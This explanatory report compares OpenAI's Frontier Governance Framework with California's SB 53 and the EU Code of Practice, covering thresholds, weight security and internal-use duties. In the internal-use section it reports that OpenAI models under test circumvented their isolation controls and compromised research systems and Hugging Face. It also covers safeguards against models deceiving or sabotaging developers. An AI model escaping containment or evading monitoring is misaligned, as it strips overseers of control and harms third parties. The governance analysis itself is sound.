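# OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and the California and EU rules it answers

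## Why OpenAI published the framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 20-page document, on its website on 28 May 2026. It describes how the company assesses and limits the most serious risks from its most capable AI models: large cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation of the public, and people losing control of a model. OpenAI wrote it to answer SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI still keeps its older, voluntary policy on severe AI risks, the Preparedness Framework.

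### Safety frameworks as a voluntary practice

An AI company's safety framework is a written policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need special protection. The company first identifies how a model could contribute to a disaster, for instance by guiding an amateur through making a known pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for the danger to be real, and tests new models against it. If a model seems to have reached the threshold, the policy requires safeguards before release, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring for misuse, or securing the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run a copy). If the safeguards are inadequate, the company does not release the model.

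METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies include some deployment safeguards, but only nine contain capability thresholds and only eight give conditions under which the company would halt development.

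OpenAI was among the early adopters, issuing its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revising it in April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to be on this list: there must be a plausible path to severe harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, the harm must be severe, it must not have been possible with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Five other areas, including nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to act for long stretches without human direction, are on a secondary list for research. OpenAI had tracked persuasion before, but it is now on neither list.

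Each tracked category has a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical threshold, for capabilities that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
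| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of valuable vulnerabilities | Finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Automates AI research fully, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

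OpenAI's duties depend on which threshold a model reaches. If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have security controls while developing it and adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI needs only the security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It has not yet specified which safeguards would suffice at that level, so it promises to halt further development until it has. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

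All this was OpenAI's own policy, which it could rewrite. California's legislators were concerned about relying on such voluntary policies. In SB 53's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, they acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

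### California, Brussels and OpenAI's letter

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. His first, SB 1047, would have required safety tests on some models before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025, and SB 53 followed their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

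The statute applies to developers who train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. It chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but departing from them now breaks the law.

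In Europe the obligation comes from the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's power to enforce them began only a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to explain what these duties mean in practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign, such as Meta, must still satisfy the Act by other means. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. The chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models (European Commission, *The General-Purpose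 AI Code of Practice*, 2025), and OpenAI is one of them.

On 11 July 2025, a day after the Code was published, OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign, provided that the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the text. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) described it as the second leading developer to commit, after the French company Mistral AI. OpenAI had signed by 1 August, when the Commission confirmed the Code and included the company in the first list of signatories, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

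In Sacramento the company was less willing. It had opposed SB 1047 hard, and it did not support SB 53 either until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its preferred alternative is on record. On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom while the legislature was still working on the bill. In the letter, Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he asked the state to consider developers compliant with its requirements when they sign a parallel framework such as the EU Code, or when they enter a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both. (Lehane dated the announcement on the Code to "last week"; it was a month old.)

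Lehane argued partly that the Code already contained much of what California was considering, and that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. He also argued that federal bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because the tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. The argument about duplication has some force, since the two regimes overlap. The argument about testing has little bearing on SB 53 as enacted, which requires companies to publish and report but gives the state no testing role. Lehane's wording also set a low bar, because a developer would have satisfied California by signing the Code, even if it didn't comply with the Code afterward.

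California did not adopt the proposal. SB 53 allows only one narrow substitution. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules as equivalent to its own, and a developer may then follow those instead. No foreign code qualifies, and nothing replaces the duty to publish a framework. OpenAI therefore needed a published framework for California by 1 January 2026, regardless of what it had signed in the EU.

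### January to May 2026

OpenAI published the Governance Framework almost five months after that date. In the meantime it seems to have relied on its Preparedness Framework. The best evidence is a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity "under our Preparedness Framework". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking SB 53. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group argued that once a model is High in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives or sabotages its developers, and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied them. OpenAI answered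 that the safeguards were required only if the model could also operate on its own over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

Both sides based their arguments about Californian law on the text of the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had had a different SB 53 framework, naming it would have been an obvious defence, but in Nolan's account the company did not do so. Around May 2026, OpenAI's help page on the AI Act for European customers also still referred readers to its system cards and the Preparedness Framework; the current version of the page, *EU AI Act*, adds the Governance Framework. This evidence strongly suggests that the Preparedness Framework was serving as OpenAI's SB 53 framework, although OpenAI does not appear to have explicitly designated it as such.

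Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was also a poor fit for SB 53. OpenAI had finished it five months before California enacted the law, and had designed it for disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, while SB 53's threshold is more than fifty. The Codex dispute also showed that a loosely worded voluntary promise can create legal risk once a statute makes it enforceable. These would be good reasons to write a separate document for regulators, but OpenAI has not said they were its reasons.

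### The publication of 28 May

In a short, mildly worded announcement, OpenAI (2026) introduced the Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements". "Emerging" was a loose description, since the Californian law had been in force for five months and the European duties for nearly ten, although the Commission's enforcement powers were still about nine weeks away. There were no federal requirements to align with. President Trump had just scrapped an order on voluntary reviews of AI models on the day set for its signing, CIO Dive reported.

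According to its introduction, the document's legal status differs between California and the EU. For California, OpenAI states that "this FGF [Frontier Governance Framework] is our Frontier AI Framework", the term SB 53 uses for the policy that a large developer must publish and obey. For the EU, the same 20 pages are only the "publicly available summary" of a Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI wrote one public document for both jurisdictions after failing to persuade California to accept compliance with EU rules in place of compliance with state law.

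The Preparedness Framework stays in force alongside the Governance Framework. OpenAI calls the older policy "the foundation" and says the new one applies the relevant parts of it to specific regulatory obligations. The Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law demands. It may therefore use a different definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not depend on the computing thresholds in the statutes. Neither document is complete alone. The Governance Framework, for instance, refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. OpenAI also credits METR's original proposal as a source, so a document written to meet legal obligations draws on earlier voluntary work as well. Two months later, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) still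 described the Governance Framework as building on the older policy.

By then OpenAI's tone towards California had changed. In a June 2026 blueprint for federal policy, it listed SB 53 among the "harmonized approaches" that Congress and the administration should build on. In August it asked the state to make the law stricter.

Marchetti (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, called the Governance Framework OpenAI's first public document to map its internal practices explicitly to both the California and EU rules. OpenAI did not claim this in its announcement, but the description seems reasonably accurate given the company's earlier publications. When OpenAI decided to sign the Code in July 2025, it added a note to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) that cited the Preparedness Framework and its system cards as groundwork,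 but only in general terms and without mentioning California. Lehane's letter a month later discussed both sets of rules without showing how OpenAI's practices met either. "Map" is still too strong a word, since OpenAI arranged the document by subject and seldom cites a particular provision of either text. The document was also not a first for the industry, since Microsoft already had a policy called the Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect (TensorFeed, 2026).

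## What California and the EU require, and where the framework answers

Because OpenAI arranged the Governance Framework by subject, anyone checking it against the laws has to start from the legal texts and work back. The Californian text is short. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 on safety frameworks, a large developer must describe how it approaches ten matters:

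1. incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when it decides to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
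5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to owe new disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
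9. internal governance that ensures the company carries out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The statute sets no minimum level of detail for these descriptions, so a developer could probably satisfy most of the items with a paragraph of general prose. A cautious legal department also has some reason to keep the text vague, because each precise promise is legally binding.

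### The Code's ten commitments

The European text is much longer. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code of Practice, contains ten commitments, most of them divided into more detailed "measures". Commitment 1 is to adopt, implement and update a safety framework. Under Commitments 2 to 4, the company identifies the systemic risks from a model, analyses each of them, and then decides whether they are acceptable. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, and Commitment 6 covers security against theft and unauthorised access. The company must also report on each model to the AI Office (7), assign responsibility for risk within its organisation (8), track and report serious incidents (9), and keep records and publish summaries (10).

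Measure 1.1 specifies what the framework itself must contain. It starts with a high-level description of the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, both those in operation and those it plans. The Code's glossary counts governance as a form of mitigation, so this description has to extend to nearly the whole chapter, including how the company allocates responsibility and promotes a sound attitude to risk among its staff. The framework must also contain:

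- the trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life, with a justification;
- the criteria for acceptable risk, including the risk tiers, with a justification;
- the safeguards that the company would need at each tier;
- estimates of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have already reached;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed with a model, and by what process;
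- who is responsible for managing systemic risk;
- how the company updates the framework.

The Code requires justification much more often than SB 53 does. SB 53 requires a developer to justify changes to its framework and any redactions, but not its choice of thresholds.

### Wording from both laws

The Governance Framework takes headings from both the Code and SB 53. Three consecutive headings, "Systemic risk identification", "Systemic risk analysis" and "Systemic risk acceptance determination", are the titles of the Code's Commitments 2, 3 and 4. In the security section, "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" is the title of a part of the Code's security appendix. The heading on incidents, "Critical safety incident identification and response", comes from item 8 of SB 53. Another heading, "Protection of unreleased model weights", combines the Code's "Protection of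 unreleased model parameters" with SB 53's "unreleased model weights".

OpenAI also borrows whole phrases. Its definition of cyber risk ends with the same words as the Code's: "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". Its definition of loss of control combines the EU and California rules. The first half, on people's inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, comes from the EU. The second half covers a model that evades control or commits what would be a crime if a person did it. California's statute counts both dangers among its catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

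OpenAI also cut some of the Code's wording. The Code requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI kept the rest of that sentence almost intact, including a clause about the model's "release and distribution strategy", but omitted the robustness requirement. This may not matter much in practice, because OpenAI says elsewhere that outside experts may stress-test its safeguards.

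A less obvious omission is the definition of "appropriate", a word OpenAI took from the Code and uses throughout. The Code defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A European regulator could presumably still apply that definition, but a Californian court would have less reason to.

Any company working from the Code might arrive at a similar outline. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer based mainly on the Code, also begins with risk identification, analysis and acceptance. OpenAI provides no table of correspondences, which would have been more useful to readers than matching headings. It refers to a specific provision of either law only once, citing Appendix 2.2 of the Code in a passage on updating model reports.

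Even outsiders can make such a table. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists relevant passages from companies' public documents for each measure in the third draft of the Code. OpenAI could do the same more easily for its own practices, since it can also see its unpublished documents.

### The duties and OpenAI's answers

In the table below, an answer is concrete if an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check whether the company had done what the answer describes. A general assurance expresses an intention or leaves the matter to OpenAI's discretion. Silence means the published document doesn't address the point. The labels apply only to the text. A general assurance may well satisfy SB 53, and OpenAI may do things the document doesn't describe.

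| Duty | Legal source | Framework section | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporate standards and best practices | SB 53, item 1 | 1, 3 | General assurance: names several standards but, apart from security certification, not what it took from them |
| Identify risks through a structured process and develop scenarios | Code, Commitment 2 | 2.1 | General assurance: names four risks but sets out no scenarios |
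| Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Code, Commitment 3 | 2.2 | General assurance: estimates exist for three risks, with no method or figures |
| Define capability thresholds or tiers | SB 53, item 2; Code, Commitment 4 | 2.4 | Concrete for cyberattacks, weapons and, provisionally, loss of control; no tiers for manipulation |
| Justify how the criteria ensure acceptable risk | Code, Measure 1.1 | 2.3 | General assurance: a "holistic judgment" with "appropriate safety margins" |
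| Apply mitigations based on the assessments | SB 53, item 3; Code, Commitment 5 | 2.5 | General assurance: OpenAI tailors them to the model's capability and deployment |
| Describe the safeguards needed at each tier | Code, Measure 1.1 | None | Silence |
| Review risks and safeguards before deployment | SB 53, item 4; Code, Commitment 4 | 2.3, 2.5 | Concrete: tests before deployment and a written justification |
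| Review them before extensive internal use | SB 53, item 4 | 2.5 | General assurance: a brief mention |
| Assess and manage risks from internal use | SB 53, item 10 | 1, 2.5 | General assurance: applies "in some cases" |
| Use third parties to assess risks and safeguards | SB 53, item 5; Code, Appendix 3.5 | 5 | General assurance: OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Explain how outside input affects decisions to proceed | Code, Measure 1.1 | 2.5, 5 | General assurance: experts may advise the Safety Advisory Group |
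| Run lighter tests at justified trigger points | Code, Measure 1.1 | 4 | General assurance: two possible triggers, no firm commitment to test |
| Estimate when models will pass the highest tier reached | Code, Measure 1.1 | None | Silence |
| Secure unreleased model weights | SB 53, item 7; Code, Commitment 6 | 3 | Concrete: a list of controls |
| Specify the attackers that security must withstand | Code, Commitment 6 | None | Silence |
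| Report on each model and keep the report current | Code, Commitment 7 | 4 | Concrete: includes a six-monthly check for the most capable models |
| Decide when a modified model needs new disclosures | SB 53, item 6 | 4 | General assurance: reasons for updating reports on EU models, no test of "substantially modified" |
| Identify and respond to serious incidents | SB 53, item 8; Code, Commitment 9 | 2.6 | Concrete in outline: the detail is in an unpublished response plan |
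| Ensure internal governance and allocate responsibility | SB 53, item 9; Code, Commitment 8 | 6 | General assurance: names the responsible companies and an Irish board, and refers to the Preparedness Framework for detail |
| Promote a healthy risk culture | Code, Commitment 8 | None | Silence |
| Revisit and update the framework | SB 53, item 6; Code, Commitment 1 | 7 | Concrete: yearly assessment, publication of material changes within 30 days |

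Of the 22 points, the framework answers twelve with general assurances and six concretely, and it doesn't address the other four. Someone else might sort a few of the rows differently. For example, the governance answer refers to the Preparedness Framework, which makes it more informative than its label suggests, as long as that document doesn't change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

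The most consequential omission seems to be the link between tiers and safeguards. OpenAI describes what a model at each tier can do and says separately that it adapts its safeguards to capability, but it doesn't say what changes when a model moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The Preparedness Framework does attach safeguards to its High and Critical levels, whose wording on cyberattacks and biological weapons closely resembles that of Tiers 2 and 3. Readers can therefore guess which safeguards apply at those tiers.

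The framework leaves four points unaddressed, all of them from the Code. It addresses each of SB 53's ten items at least in part, though several only briefly. This is roughly what one would expect, because the same document is the whole framework in California and only a summary in the EU.

### A whole framework and a summary

California allows a developer to redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then describe and justify the redactions, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. OpenAI's document describes no redactions, so it seems that OpenAI has no fuller, unpublished SB 53 framework, and that anything missing from the 20 pages is missing from the framework itself unless the Preparedness Framework covers it.

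Under the EU's Code, a signatory must give the AI Office access to its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. A framework is confirmed once the company's own governance bodies have given the necessary approvals. The company has to publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards, and the Code does not require it to mark or explain the cuts.

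The Code requires the public summary of a Model Report to include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the mitigations, but it sets no comparable minimum for the summary of a framework. OpenAI could probably have published a much less detailed summary and still have followed the Code. The full framework may also be older than the summary, because a signatory has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, while the Code gives no separate deadline for the public version.

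The missing timeline estimates show the problem this creates for readers. For each risk that has tiers, the Code requires a company to estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company must also give its assumptions and uncertainties. OpenAI published no such estimates. California's SB 53 doesn't require them, and OpenAI may have given them to the AI Office. It would have a legitimate reason not to publish them, since forecasts of when a model will reach a tier also reveal something about product plans.

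Still, an estimate would have been useful to people outside the company. On 1 September 2026, about three months after publishing the Governance Framework, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, given suitable tools and access, without human direction at every stage. That is very close to the Governance Framework's description of Tier 3, its highest cyber tier.

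Readers of the May document could not tell whether OpenAI thought such a model was months or years away. OpenAI may not have known. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the company's evidence about Astra as preliminary. But the Code allows for this kind of uncertainty, and OpenAI would have told the public more by giving a wide range of dates than by giving none.

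### Securing unreleased weights

OpenAI's answer on model weights is one of the best in its framework. Item 7 of SB 53 covers unauthorised modification or transfer of unreleased weights by people inside or outside the company.

OpenAI deals most fully with the transfer of model weights. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and monitors them continuously. Its access controls include multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one party, and detailed logs. The sites that host the hardware also have access controls and inspections. OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and restricts their outgoing connections by default, which makes it harder for a person or a model to send the weights elsewhere.

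OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for anomalous activity to guard against insider threats. It protects against outsiders by scanning for vulnerabilities and using penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into its systems. It also relies on outside assurance from SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine whether security controls have worked over a period of time, and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

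The framework says less about tampering with model weights than about theft. Restricting access protects against both, and OpenAI lists "integrity" among the general aims of its security programme, but it mentions no specific check that would reveal altered weights.

Most of these controls are specific enough to verify. For example, an auditor can check whether access to the weights needs more than one approval. The document gives less detail on how often the controls are applied and how strong they are. OpenAI reviews access permissions "regularly", whereas the Code specifies at least every six months. Since SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's practices, OpenAI's answer is more than enough for California. For the EU, a reader would also want to know which attackers the controls are meant to stop, because a defence that stops a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence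 service.

### Internal use

The framework's answer on internal use is much weaker, although SB 53 covers the subject in three places. Item 4 covers the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and item 10 covers the resulting risks. Separately from the framework, a developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services. Internal use matters because a company can use a more capable model internally than any it sells, and can give that model access to research systems that no customer would reach.

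OpenAI addresses internal use in two short passages of its framework. In the introduction, it writes that its processes apply to models it has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, but for internal use they cover only the risk that a model gets around oversight. Later, it says it may approve a model for continued development and internal use, "where applicable", if the residual risk is acceptable.

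The first passage is narrower than the statute. In SB 53, a model circumventing oversight is one example of a risk from internal use, and an employee misusing an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack would be another. OpenAI's wording covers only circumvention of oversight, and only "in some cases", which it does not identify. OpenAI also does not specify when internal use becomes extensive enough to call for a review. The tests it describes in most detail take place "before deployment", and it sets no equivalent point for testing before employees start using a model.

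OpenAI states that risk assessment may take place during development, and its tiers for loss of control include a model's ability to evade monitoring. The sandboxes described in the security section help contain a model under test, and the Preparedness Framework's safeguards for Critical models also apply during development. Together, these would make a reasonable start on item 10. But OpenAI leaves the reader to connect them, and the public text doesn't specify which internal models OpenAI will monitor.

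This gap became important within a few months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A model getting past its developer's controls before release is very close to the danger in item 10, though lawyers could argue about whether a test counts as "internal use" under SB 53.

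OpenAI has since explained much more about its internal safeguards in separate publications. In August it made a new form of monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its more capable models. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Constantin. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The company said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has separate sections on containing models during research and monitoring them in internal deployment.

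These publications are a better guide to OpenAI's approach to internal risk than the Governance Framework. But they don't have the same legal standing, because a practice OpenAI describes only in a blog post is not obviously part of the framework it must follow.

### Duties outside the framework

Some of SB 53's duties apply regardless of what a developer writes in its framework. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

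SB 53 also prohibits any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. The same ban covers what a large developer says about its compliance with its own framework. It does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 requires a framework to describe the use of third parties, but section 22757.12 does not require an independent audit of whether the company follows its framework. California has begun to set up a system for such audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two acts that Newsom signed in September. One sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. The other creates a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered people may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. An audit of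 compliance with an SB 53 framework would seem to fit that description, but in Xinhua's account neither act requires a company to commission one. OpenAI supported both acts. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that nine days after signing them, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. California may therefore add to companies' duties.

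Employees are currently among the few people who could notice that a company was ignoring its framework. SB 53 protects some of them, the "covered employees" responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A developer must let them disclose substantial dangers to public safety, or violations of SB 53, without retaliation, either within the company or to outside authorities, including the state's Attorney General and federal regulators. The Attorney General must also publish annual summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

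Critics consider the protected group too small. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics wanted. The definition does seem to exclude many people who might discover a problem. For example, an engineer who trains models but has no role in handling safety incidents might find evidence that the company skipped a test and still not be covered.

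The Code covers a wider group but gives it less protection. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against "any person" who gives the authorities information from their work about systemic risks, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it. These are only indicators in a voluntary code, although the EU's separate whistleblower directive still applies. The experts who chaired the drafting thought existing European protections were insufficient. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for AI whistleblowers, with the option to communicate anonymously.

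The Governance Framework lists "employee escalation" as one way OpenAI may learn of an incident, but doesn't mention whistleblower rights or retaliation. SB 53 doesn't require a framework to cover them. The Code does require the full European version to describe, at least at a high level, how the company promotes a healthy risk culture, and OpenAI left that subject out of its public summary.

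## Which models and which harms are covered

OpenAI's commitments in the Governance Framework apply when California or the EU regulates the model and the danger counts as a "systemic risk". OpenAI uses that term for the risks each law covers, although the laws define those risks very differently.

### Computing power and revenue

Both laws identify the most advanced models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, usually measured in floating-point operations. The AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, such as a single multiplication. Computers store floating-point numbers in a form similar to scientific notation.

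SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run. If OpenAI trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the resulting model would be a frontier model under the law.

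The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can contest this, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties apply until the Commission accepts its arguments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

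California has no such flexibility, so SB 53 does not cover a very capable model trained with less compute than its threshold, but still covers an outdated model above it. An early draft would have let the state's Attorney General redefine which developers the law covers, but under the enacted version only the legislature can change the definitions. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, starting by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

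SB 53's heavier duties also depend on the $500 million revenue test. The test counts the revenue of parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies, so a rich company can't avoid these duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. The July 2025 draft had no revenue test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups. The EU has no revenue test for these models, although the Code of Practice lets small and mid-sized companies comply in simpler ways.

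OpenAI's framework covers any model that meets either law's definition and sets no threshold of its own. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sold in Europe would therefore be covered, even though SB 53 would not apply to it. OpenAI doesn't list the covered models or give training figures, so it is hard for outsiders to check which products are included. A dangerous model below both thresholds could still fall under the Preparedness Framework.

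### Models that OpenAI has not released

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, a phrase taken from SB 53. Its processes for managing that risk cover internal models only "in some cases", so a danger from an unreleased model can count as a systemic risk and still fall outside those processes.

SB 53 gives little support for that limit. Under the statute, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Use by the company's own staff is not deployment, so the law mentions internal use separately, and it makes no exception for models that stay inside the company. The law's coverage is unclear only for models still in training. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to pass 10²⁶ operations,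 but the model may not be a frontier model until training passes that number.

If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, its duties there begin well before release. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which may happen during training. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They run lighter tests at chosen points, based, for example, on time, training compute or the number of people with access, and complete a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market.

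Pistillo (2025) explains in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that it is an open question whether the Act covers a model its developer never sells. The argument against coverage rests mostly on the Act's text. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

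The case for coverage relies partly on the same recital, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. Pistillo points out that a model is of little use to a company's staff until someone connects it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of a system. Excluding such models would also be odd, because the Act would then apply to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable ones. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this exception narrowly because the Act treats product-oriented research separately.

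In its FAQ, the European Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. This would plausibly cover an unreleased model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot, but perhaps not one that researchers in San Francisco use only for experiments. The Commission's interpretation isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

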